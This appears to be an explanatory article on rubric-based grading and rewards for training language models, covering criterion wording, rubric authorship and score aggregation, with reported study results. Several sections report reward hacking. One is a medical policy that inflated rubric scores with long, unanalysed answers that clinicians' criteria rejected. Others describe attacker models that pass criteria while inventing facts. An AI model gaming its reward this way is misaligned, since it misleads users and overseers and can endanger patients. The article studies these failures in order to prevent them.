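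| Clear | The answer connects the scattering to what a person sees, by explaining that scattered blue light reaches our eyes from all over the sky. | "Wherever you look up, some of that blue light is coming towards you." | "Air scatters blue light more than red. That's why." |
| Accurate | The answer gives a false cause of the sky's colour, such as a reflection of the sea. A false cause that the answer corrects does not count. | "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean." | "Many people think the sky reflects the sea, but deserts have blue skies too." |
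| Engaging | The answer uses something a child can see or try, and explains what it shows about light. Naming the thing without the explanation does not count. | "At sunset the light crosses more air, which scatters most of the blue away and leaves the red." | "It's just like at sunset." |
| Mentions light | The answer includes the fact that air scatters blue light more than red. "Bounces around" counts as scattering, but "bends" does not. | "Air bounces blue light around far more than red." | "The air bends blue light." |

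Under the new wording, the 130-word answer with the sunset example now earns that point only if it explains why the sunset is red. This requirement also makes the criterion harder for a policy to exploit. The list of words settles whether "molecule" is a technical term for a twelve-year-old.

Other cases remain open, such as an answer claiming that air scatters blue light more than any other colour. This is false, because air scatters violet light even more. A strict judge could treat it as an error, while a teacher might accept it at this level. Very fine dust can also scatter blue light more than red, so the writer must also decide whether to accept an answer that credits dust instead of air. Writers usually find such cases only when they try the criteria on real answers.

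The rewrites also narrow the standard. The fourth row's criterion is easier to apply than "engaging" because it covers only part of what the word means, so an answer that explains a sunset would pass even if children found it tedious.

### What happened when researchers changed the wording

Huynh and colleagues tested several changes to rubrics on answers that people had already scored. One dataset contained school essays on three questions, with overall scores and scores for traits such as ideas and word choice. The other, InfoBench, had 250 answers from language models. Three experts had scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed an instruction and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both 2024 models that newer models have surpassed.

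The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how a judge and the human raters order every pair of answers. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship. Huynh and colleagues used a version that adjusts for ties.

The judge received the separate criteria in three ways. The batched version put all of them in one call, and the separate version used one call for each. The edited version kept the separate calls and added three human-scored examples (high, middle and low) and, where available, background on the task. The human scores always came from the original rubrics.

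| Task | Judge | Batched | Separate | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First essay question, ideas | GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| First essay question, ideas | Llama | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| First essay question, word choice | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| First essay question, word choice | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instruction following | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

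Adding examples and context helped GPT-4o on all 13 essay traits. Its increase from 0.474 to 0.552 on ideas means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 78 percent of pairs as the humans did, up from 74 percent. Llama didn't gain on ideas, but it had started at 0.552, where GPT-4o finished, so the additions may have been unnecessary. Across the 13 traits, Llama improved significantly on two and got significantly worse on three. Because the edited version added examples and context together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

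On instruction following, the examples made no significant difference to the yes-or-no verdicts. They came from other instructions with other questions, so the judge could learn little from them about the question at hand. The type of example may also matter. When the researchers cut the number of examples for overall essay scores from between 10 and 18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first essay question, where the examples came with explanations of their scores, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on another, where they didn't.

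Asking each question in a separate call had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's agreement on instruction following from 0.167 to 0.464. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards yes. Results on the essays were more mixed. Llama agreed better with humans on 11 of the 13 traits when it scored them separately, while GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four. Huynh and colleagues suspect that a judge with a poor first impression of a text marks it down on everything that follows. Anthropic also recommends an isolated judge for each dimension of quality. The extra calls cost more.

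The evidence that complexity reduces agreement is weaker. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed least with human scores on the essay question with the most complicated rubric, at 0.437, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two. But the essay questions and scales also differed. Agreement was also low under a strict rule for combining trait scores, which ranks one essay above another only if it is no worse on any trait. With separate calls, agreement between GPT-4o's combined scores and the humans' overall scores was only 0.279 on the first essay question.

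Better wording also can't make a judge agree with people who disagree with each other. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's overall scores were 0.792 where all three experts had given the same score, 0.559 where two had, and 0.220 where all three differed.

The instructions that accompany a criterion can also affect grading. *Rubricon* (2026) compared two grading prompts against more than 3,400 expert verdicts, keeping the criteria and answers the same. The four judges generally agreed with the experts more when they used the paper's own prompt. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a tool that scores answers from 0 to 1, but OpenAI is retiring the tool.

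Sharma and colleagues tested wording on newer models than Huynh and colleagues did. They added short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. When the judge chose between two verdicts, agreement with human annotators rose by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. They then had a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, and agreement dropped by 19 to 22 points. They suggest the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The starting figures match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison seems to use only one judge.

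Han and Kim came closer to repeating the work of Huynh and colleagues on current models, although their experiment was different. They split existing rubrics into smaller clauses and found the ones on which their five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human scores. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but agreement with expert scores did not detectably change (Kendall's tau went from 0.501 to 0.494). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

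Splitting the rubrics didn't help by itself. On the summaries, it slightly lowered agreement among the judges, from 0.577 to 0.556. But the judges still gave one score for each quality, so this didn't test separate verdicts. Rewriting the whole rubric, with instructions to add no new requirements, changed agreement with humans by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. That suggests the harm Sharma and colleagues found came more from the added material than from using a model as editor.

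An editor can remove an ambiguity without knowing which meaning the human raters had in mind. For example, if judges disagree about whether "bounces around" counts as scattering, a model can reword the criterion so that they all reject the phrase, even though the teacher who wrote the criterion would have accepted it. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

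## Who should write the criteria?

Fixing an ambiguous criterion requires knowing what its author meant to reward, so it matters who the author is. Developers take criteria from experts in the field, from a strong language model, or from records of which answers people preferred. Each source can supply a rubric before grading starts, whereas some graders write new principles for every prompt.

### Experts

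For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. For each task, a professional wrote a question that they or their clients might really ask, then 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for it. They placed each criterion at one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, then chose a weight from that level's range. Weights ran from −10 to 10 overall. One task is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. An answer earns 10 points for the correct formula for the liquidity ratio and 7 for at least two payment-timing tactics from a list of six.

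A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automatic check looked for breaches of the design rules, such as two requirements in one criterion. Experts who hadn't written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". They agreed with 93.9 percent, which means they still disagreed with about one criterion in sixteen after the earlier checks.

Experts found it harder to agree on how to apply the criteria. When two of them graded answers to 101 of the tasks, their agreement was 0.589 after correction for chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.605. The 93.9 percent figure isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with these scores, but evidently two experts can accept a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

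For the Nvidia benchmark *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting produced 80 tasks without help from language models. Writing the question and 15 to 60 criteria and grading three answers took 10 to 20 hours per task, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. The hourly pay was often higher than in full-time jobs in these fields. The specialists had to justify every criterion in writing, and reviewers marked 41.4 percent of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

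Two other specialists then repeated 1,127 of the verdicts, and agreement reached 0.912. The benchmark's sample criteria each require a single statement, for example that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. This may explain why graders agreed so much more than on PRBench, although the fields and the measure of agreement also differed. Once the criteria exist, applying them is cheap. The open model gpt-oss-120B could grade the public half of the benchmark for about 50 cents, and its overall score as a judge was 1.5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which cost $41.46 to run.

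Making rubrics specific to a question seems to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that human-written rubrics for a particular question identified the better of two answers more accurately than coarser rubrics did. However, the worse answer came from a model that had followed randomly chosen rubrics, so the two were probably easier to tell apart than two answers from the same policy.

### Strong models

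Training can use far more questions than experts can write rubrics for. At one hour per rubric, the 110,000 questions in the RubricHub dataset would take one expert about sixty working years. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write the rubrics in three stages. In the first, a model drafts criteria from the question, a sample answer and a list of rules for good rubrics, because criteria based on the question alone tend to be generic or invented. In the second, a model combines drafts from different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, by merging duplicates and resolving conflicts. In the third, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, a rubric with the criterion "Is the code correct?" might gain another about handling an edge case within a given running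 time.

To measure the effect of each stage, the team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote. Before this training, the model scored 22.8. Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a direct prompt raised the score to 60.9, and the three stages raised it to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the directly prompted rubrics. A better procedure can still help a lot when the existing rubrics are weak. On the medical questions from Rubrics as Rewards, training with the original rubrics produced a score of 47.7, and training with rubrics from the new pipeline produced 62.1, although newer models may account for part of that difference.

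Adding negative criteria, which penalise errors, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. A rubric writer who follows the advice to penalise errors should therefore check that the judge can detect them.

Models also make mistakes that an expert would notice. For *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, experts inspected criteria from several sources. The worst were those that a model had written from memory, without survey articles, and the experts flagged 11 percent of these as vacuous, wrong or unclear. Some criteria in the study cited papers that don't exist.

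Criteria are harder to write when the question is vague, whoever writes them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, give the example of "explain machine learning", which has so many good answers that no list of criteria could cover them, so the author has to fall back on vague criteria. Narrowing the question carelessly can make matters worse. In one case, a model rewrote a question about safe testosterone levels to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The resulting rubric required a figure from that guideline, and all four sample answers from the policy failed all six criteria, so the rubric couldn't tell them apart.

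The QUBRIC method starts with answers from four strong models and extracts the points that a full answer should contain. It then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case about a powerlifter with an unusually high reading, and 10 of the 13 new criteria separated the same number of sample answers. A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong answer with one from the policy, the model being trained, and identifying what the policy left out. A filter then keeps only the questions with a policy pass rate between 20 and 50 percent.

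The table gives scores on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test that compares answers in pairs, after training on different versions of the questions.

| Questions used in rubric training | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | 71.0 |
| Original questions | 68.6 |
| Questions reworded but no narrower | 67.1 |
| Scenarios without the extracted points | 73.6 |
| Full QUBRIC method | 76.5 |

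Training with rubrics for the original questions left the policy slightly worse than before. The full method also lowered the policy's score on IFEval, a test of strict formatting instructions, from 84.0 to 82.3. It works only where the developer can choose the questions, because someone grading answers to vague questions from real users can't replace those questions with scenarios.

### Human preferences

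A method that infers criteria from preference data has to supply the reasons the data leave out. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains two models to do this. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The other, the judge, reads the rubric and two answers and predicts which answer is labeled as preferred in the data. Both models receive a reward when the prediction is correct.

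The team alternates between training the judge and training the rubric writer, keeping the other fixed each time, because if both changed at once, the judge would have to learn from rubrics that kept shifting. The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 74.8 percent accuracy across a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for a writer and judge that learned separately from examples and 58.9 percent for the same base model without training. The writer never sees the answers, so it can't tell the judge which one to pick. But as with DeepSeek's grader, the reward doesn't measure whether the criteria are sensible.

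In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) look for criteria that apply across many prompts. For each of 1,000 pairs of answers, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differ. The method then merges criteria that measure the same thing. In one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, of which 20 went into the final rubric. The team did this for four preference datasets, but the labels in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from a language model rather than people.

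With these rubrics, judges picked the preferred answer 65.0 percent of the time. The method had selected criteria that often distinguished two answers, but some were little help in predicting which one people preferred. Length, for instance, may separate many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Accuracy rose to 68.6 percent, about the same as the best existing method, Auto-Rubric, at 68.7 percent. With the smallest judge, however, the filtered rubrics did worse than no rubric at all.

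A second repair aimed to make the criteria harder to exploit. An attacking model was given a criterion and wrote answers meant to score well on it while defeating its purpose, such as a fluent reply to a customer that invents a returns policy. At first, 46.4 percent of these attacks both got a high score from the judge and were real violations, according to a separate model. The team then edited the criteria, for example by limiting when they apply or capping the score, and the figure fell to 36.0 percent. Agreement among judges hardly changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519. The separate model was imperfect, as a majority of three human annotators agreed with 72.7 percent of the violations it reported.

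One repair improved the rubrics' accuracy at predicting preferences, but they still let through 43.2 percent of attacks. The other made the rubrics more resistant to attacks without improving their accuracy. Among existing methods, Auto-Rubric let through the fewest attacks, 29.7 percent, but on average only 3 percent of its criteria applied to a given prompt, and judges agreed least when using it. A developer who picks a rubric for its accuracy on ordinary answers therefore can't assume that it will resist exploitation by a policy in training.

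### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

A rubric that worked well at the start of training can become useless or harmful by the end. If a policy learns to meet all five of the original blue-sky criteria every time, all its answers tie and training stalls, even if some explanations are much better than others. The policy may also develop faults that the rubric's author never saw, such as repeating the same sentence about sunsets in every answer.

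One remedy is to add criteria as training proceeds. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the language model o3-mini draws new criteria from eight pairwise comparisons of answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did better than models trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall ratings. The evaluation set stayed the same and contained none of the new criteria, so the model didn't improve merely by training on the criteria used to test it. The drawback is that the standard changes during training, so a reward of 0.7 late in training doesn't mean what it meant at the start. New criteria can also take effect before anyone has read them.

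Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, present a theoretical analysis that traces reward hacking to graders that can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. This is the distinction that matters most once a policy has become good. A weak policy rarely writes great or excellent answers, so examples have to come from stronger models or from rewrites. A reward model trained directly on those examples could learn to reward quirks of the stronger model's style, whereas a rubric can capture the substance without the quirks. The researchers therefore compare great answers that differ from one another and turn the differences into criteria, much as the third stage of RubricHub does. They report that this substantially reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy.

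Two excellent explanations of why the sky is blue might differ only in that one also explains why it isn't violet, even though violet light scatters more than blue. A new criterion could reward that addition. But a twelve-year-old might prefer the shorter explanation, and comparing the two isn't enough to determine whether the addition is an improvement.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find gaps in a rubric before training begins. It starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the question. An attacking model then writes an answer meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. For example, if a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. The attack counts only if a judge gives the answer full marks and another model confirms that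 the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.

A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The revised criteria must also follow the usual rules, such as covering one thing each. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

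Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known, averaging accuracy over nine test sets. Rubrics from a direct prompt picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 72.8 percent when it used sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric. They also trained three policies with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results are better evidence of its usefulness in training than the accuracy figures, because ordinary pairs of answers don't show what a policy will exploit. However, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, so the process could miss any fault that this model doesn't recognise.

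Rubric-ARM's writer scored 68.5 percent on the same test, below the direct prompt. It was used with a different judge from the one it trained with, and its rubrics may depend on the original judge. The writer may also be too small to match the newer Gemini model.

### Has the judgement only moved?

A sceptic could object that a model-written rubric only moves the open-ended judgement to an earlier step. If a model writes the criteria for a good explanation of why the sky is blue, its hidden standard shapes the rubric instead of the score. The objection applies fully to a criterion such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes", because the judge must still decide what is accurate. The QUBRIC study contrasts this criterion with one that requires the answer to name hydrogen bonding as the cause, which doesn't leave that decision to the judge.

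Zhang and colleagues found that judges from different model families agreed more when a criterion stated the required content than when it left the judge to decide what was required. Four judges' agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.72 when the content was stated and 0.61 when it was not. All four judges showed this gap, but its size is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 cases used criteria that left the content to the judge.

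Even a precise criterion can be wrong. In the QUBRIC experiments, the same model wrote the criteria and applied them during training, so it could have written a mistaken belief about ice into the rubric, and the error would have passed its own check. A chemist reading the rubric could have deleted that criterion before training.

The chemist would also have to review the criteria only once. In RubricHub's training runs, the policy wrote eight answers to a question on each pass through the data, for up to five passes. A rubric with 30 criteria could therefore be used to grade 40 answers, which would take 1,200 verdicts. Reviewing the 30 criteria settles the standard for all 40 answers, though the judge may still apply it incorrectly. With a holistic judge, a reviewer would have to examine the scores one at a time and couldn't be sure that the judge had used the same standard for each.

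Reuse also spreads mistakes. Roy and colleagues point out that a flaw in a rubric that applies to many prompts can affect a whole benchmark or training run. The reply to the sceptic also depends on somebody doing the review. At five minutes each, reviewing RubricHub's rubrics would take more than 9,000 hours. Reviewing a random sample would be feasible, but it would only give an estimate of how many of the remaining rubrics were faulty. ProfBench's reviewers wanted changes to two in five specialist-written criteria, so reviewers of model-written rubrics should expect to find plenty to correct.

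## How should verdicts be combined into one score?

Even if every verdict is right, the aggregation rule determines which faults an answer can make up for elsewhere.

### The weighted sum

Most developers use a normalised weighted sum. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the most it could have earned:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

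Each v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. If the positive weights add up to 8 and giving a false cause has a weight of -2, an answer that meets every positive criterion but adds the sea myth gets 6/8, or 0.75. The program raises any negative score to 0, so an answer already at 0 can add more errors without lowering its score. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this way of combining verdicts explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.

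Suppose the five original blue-sky criteria have weights of 4 for the cause, 2 for giving no false cause, 2 for explaining technical terms, 1 for the everyday example and 1 for length. A scenic answer describes the sky at noon and at sunset, explains the word "atmosphere" and stays short, but doesn't mention scattering. It meets every criterion except the cause and scores 0.6. A technical answer explains scattering correctly, but runs to 200 words, doesn't explain its terms and has no example. It meets only the first two criteria and also scores 0.6, although it is the only one that answers the question.

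This is *compensation*, where an answer can lose points on the decisive criterion and regain them on easy ones. Weighting the cause more heavily would separate these two answers, but a rubric with 30 criteria has many more small points that could make up for the lost ones.

Conjunctive grouping limits compensation by giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. If the first two blue-sky criteria form one group, worth 6, and the last three form another, worth 4, the scenic answer drops to 0.4 and the technical answer stays at 0.6.

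Under grouping, an answer that fails one criterion in a group gets no credit for the others in that group. The earlier 130-word answer, which left only "wavelength" unexplained, scores 0.8 under the sum but 0.6 under the grouping, the same as the technical answer. Grouping can also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a program combined separate verdicts that were each right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, a flawless answer would pass a group of five criteria only 77 percent of the time.

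### What a policy learned from the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how compensation affected a model during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and rubrics from RubricHub, using the weighted sum as the reward. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is based on the benchmark's detailed criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is based on criteria that practising clinicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

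Averaged over three runs, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in every run. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original model. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. One of those criteria was that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

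The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so only the first edit had an effect clearly larger than noise.

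One training rubric gives such easy points for merely repeating the question. When a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks about the cause, an answer earns 8 points for stating that the pain followed the accident and 10 for listing urgent warning signs.

### Grouped criteria and failure clauses

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, keeps the requirements but combines them differently. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. During training, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group.

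Grouping changes what a policy gains from an easy criterion. If the criteria are independent, the gain from meeting one more often is proportional to

(group's share of the total weight) × (chance that the answer meets the rest of the group)

Suppose a policy explains its terms in one blue-sky answer out of ten and keeps to the length limit in nine out of ten. Going from never giving an example to always giving one would raise its average score by 0.1 under the sum, but by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.036, under the grouping.

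Training with ProRubric produced coverage of 35.0 and appropriateness of 36.8. Both scores were better than with the sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's. The reply about the baby's fever shrank to 5,277 characters and met both clinicians' criteria. The table compares ProRubric with other versions of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
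|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

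Length doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, which barely changed when halving the response limit made the answers 42 percent shorter. Tripling the weights of critical criteria and removing credit for duplicates and formatting didn't help either. A penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but only at a strength that left coverage at 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

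The choice of judge matters more to the conclusions. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness, and no physician read the answers. On a separate set of physicians' verdicts, the model's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a balanced scale, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order.

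The researchers also showed the judges pairs of answers without any rubric. With ties and inconsistent choices excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum in 66 percent of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent. The damage from training on the sum therefore doesn't depend on one judge or one set of criteria. The benefit of ProRubric over no training is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers about two times in three, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's four times in five.

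The paper attributes ProRubric's remaining shortfall in appropriateness to a trade-off with coverage, but one of its own comparisons counts against this. The researchers trained the same base model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, without using a reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Imitation hurt performance elsewhere, including a loss of 5.7 points on a medical exam, but evidently a model can gain coverage without giving less appropriate answers.

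Missing criteria also contributed to the fall. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 43.1. The researchers don't count the added criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same things as the clinicians' criteria.

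### How strict should the groups be?

Giving partial credit for each group of criteria worked about as well as requiring every criterion in the group to hold. So did having a judge read the original list and give one overall score. In all three versions, no criterion earns points alone.

These methods differ in what a reviewer can check. A single overall score gives the reviewer no separate verdicts to dispute. ProRubric records which group of requirements failed, but not which requirement in the group was missing. A developer who wants both grouping and a verdict on each requirement could have the judge assess each requirement separately and a program apply the grouping, but this could magnify the judge's errors.

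Passing some groups can also compensate for failing another. ProRubric turned the 32 criteria for the car accident into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer could fail the group worth 59, which covers the advice to seek urgent care, and still score 174/233, or 0.75, by passing the other three. Each group's weight reflects the number and weights of its criteria, so the most urgent matter doesn't necessarily get the most weight.

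Merging everything into one group would stop this. When the researchers tried it, appropriateness was 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two thirds of cases, all eight answers to a question tied, so the policy learned nothing from them.

A failure clause can also be too strict. In the car-accident rubric, an answer fails the urgent-care group if it doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves this out would lose all 59 points. A language model wrote that clause, and the automatic checks covered only the structure of the groups, not their medical content.

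The best rule also depends on the task, and a weighted sum suits a literature review better than a question about a feverish baby. Training with the sum lowered scores on four general criteria for appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers can't explain the gain in writing. Grouping the original science criteria recovered little of the loss, perhaps because they already required actual derivations, not just mentions of them. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum on ResearchQA (61.1 to 62.9) because that benchmark rewards answers that cover many points.

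### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Educational testers have another way to combine right and wrong answers. Item response theory treats each test question as evidence about a person's ability, and takes into account how hard the question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply this to rubrics. Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

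P(criterion met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 where the answer's quality equals the criterion's difficulty. A larger a makes the rise steeper. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers keep updating it with verdicts from training. For each answer, the method finds the z that best fits all the verdicts, assuming most answers are near average, and uses that z as the reward.

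Answers with the same number of points can then receive different rewards. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that fails only the hardest criterion gets a z of 0.34, while one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. Failing the easiest criterion lowers the estimate more because it is more surprising in an otherwise good answer.

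This doesn't solve the problem of compensation and could make it worse. If the cause is the hardest of the blue-sky criteria, an otherwise good answer loses less by omitting it than by omitting an easy example. The weight of 4 that an expert gave the cause has no effect on the reward. The method measures how much a verdict reveals about quality, which may be little even when the criterion is decisive.

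It also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. This assumption may not hold for the blue-sky rubric, because explaining more terms makes it harder to stay under 150 words.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. It did 0.2 points worse with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better with Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had only one training run, so these differences may be partly due to chance. Another limitation is that the main result measures coverage, which can rise while answers become less appropriate, as the medical experiment showed. Encouragingly, the answers were typically shorter than those from training on the weighted sum.

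The stronger argument for the method is that it saves time. Once a judge has given a few verdicts, the model can estimate which remaining criterion would reveal most about the current answers. Yazdani and colleagues used these estimates to choose half the criteria for the judge to assess, and the results stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. This cut judging time on the medical and science questions by about 49 percent and the total time for a training step by 24 to 29 percent.

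### When equal weights don't count equally

A developer may give every criterion the same weight and still find that some count more. This happens when the judge returns a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study a common version of such a score:

D = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The score is positive if the judge leans towards yes, and its size reflects the judge's confidence. A criterion's *reward gain* is the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. In a weighted sum, a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its reward gain.

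Suppose a judge is sure about length but unsure about false causes. Its scores average +8 for responses within the length limit and −8 for those over it, but only +1 for responses without a false cause and −1 for those with one. The differences are 16 and 2, so with equal weights, exceeding the length limit lowers the reward eight times as much as giving a false cause.

Rescaling each criterion so that failing averages 0 and passing averages 1 made rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it, even with the correct verdicts for every answer, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on the PointRubric dataset. With Qwen3.6-27B on a harder dataset, it fell from 37.0 to 22.0 percent.

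To explain this, the researchers split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance + noise

The base signal depends on how many more criteria one answer meets. The imbalance depends on whether the criteria that only one answer meets have large or small gains, so it can favour either the better or the worse answer. On PointRubric, Mistral's scores put 99.0 percent of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.4 percent when it favoured the worse one. Rescaling removes the imbalance but magnifies the noise. In the example above, a random error of 1 on false causes becomes 0.5 after division by 2, while the same error on length becomes about 0.06.

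Their correction instead limits extreme scores so that no single criterion can dominate the comparison. It pools the judge's scores for all the answers to a prompt, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one. If the medians are −5 and 6, a score of 20 becomes 6, while a score of 3 stays the same.

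With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of perfectly ordered sets on the harder dataset to 42.1 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for the best competing method. On PointRubric it gained only 0.2 points. Counting yes-or-no verdicts did much worse in these tests, mainly because it produces many ties and the measure treats them as errors.

The researchers also trained Mistral 7B with different forms of the score. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before this training and 45.8 after training with raw scores. Training with probabilities gave 48.5 and with limited scores 52.2, averaged over three runs. The comparison didn't include a reward based on yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show that developers who use those should switch.

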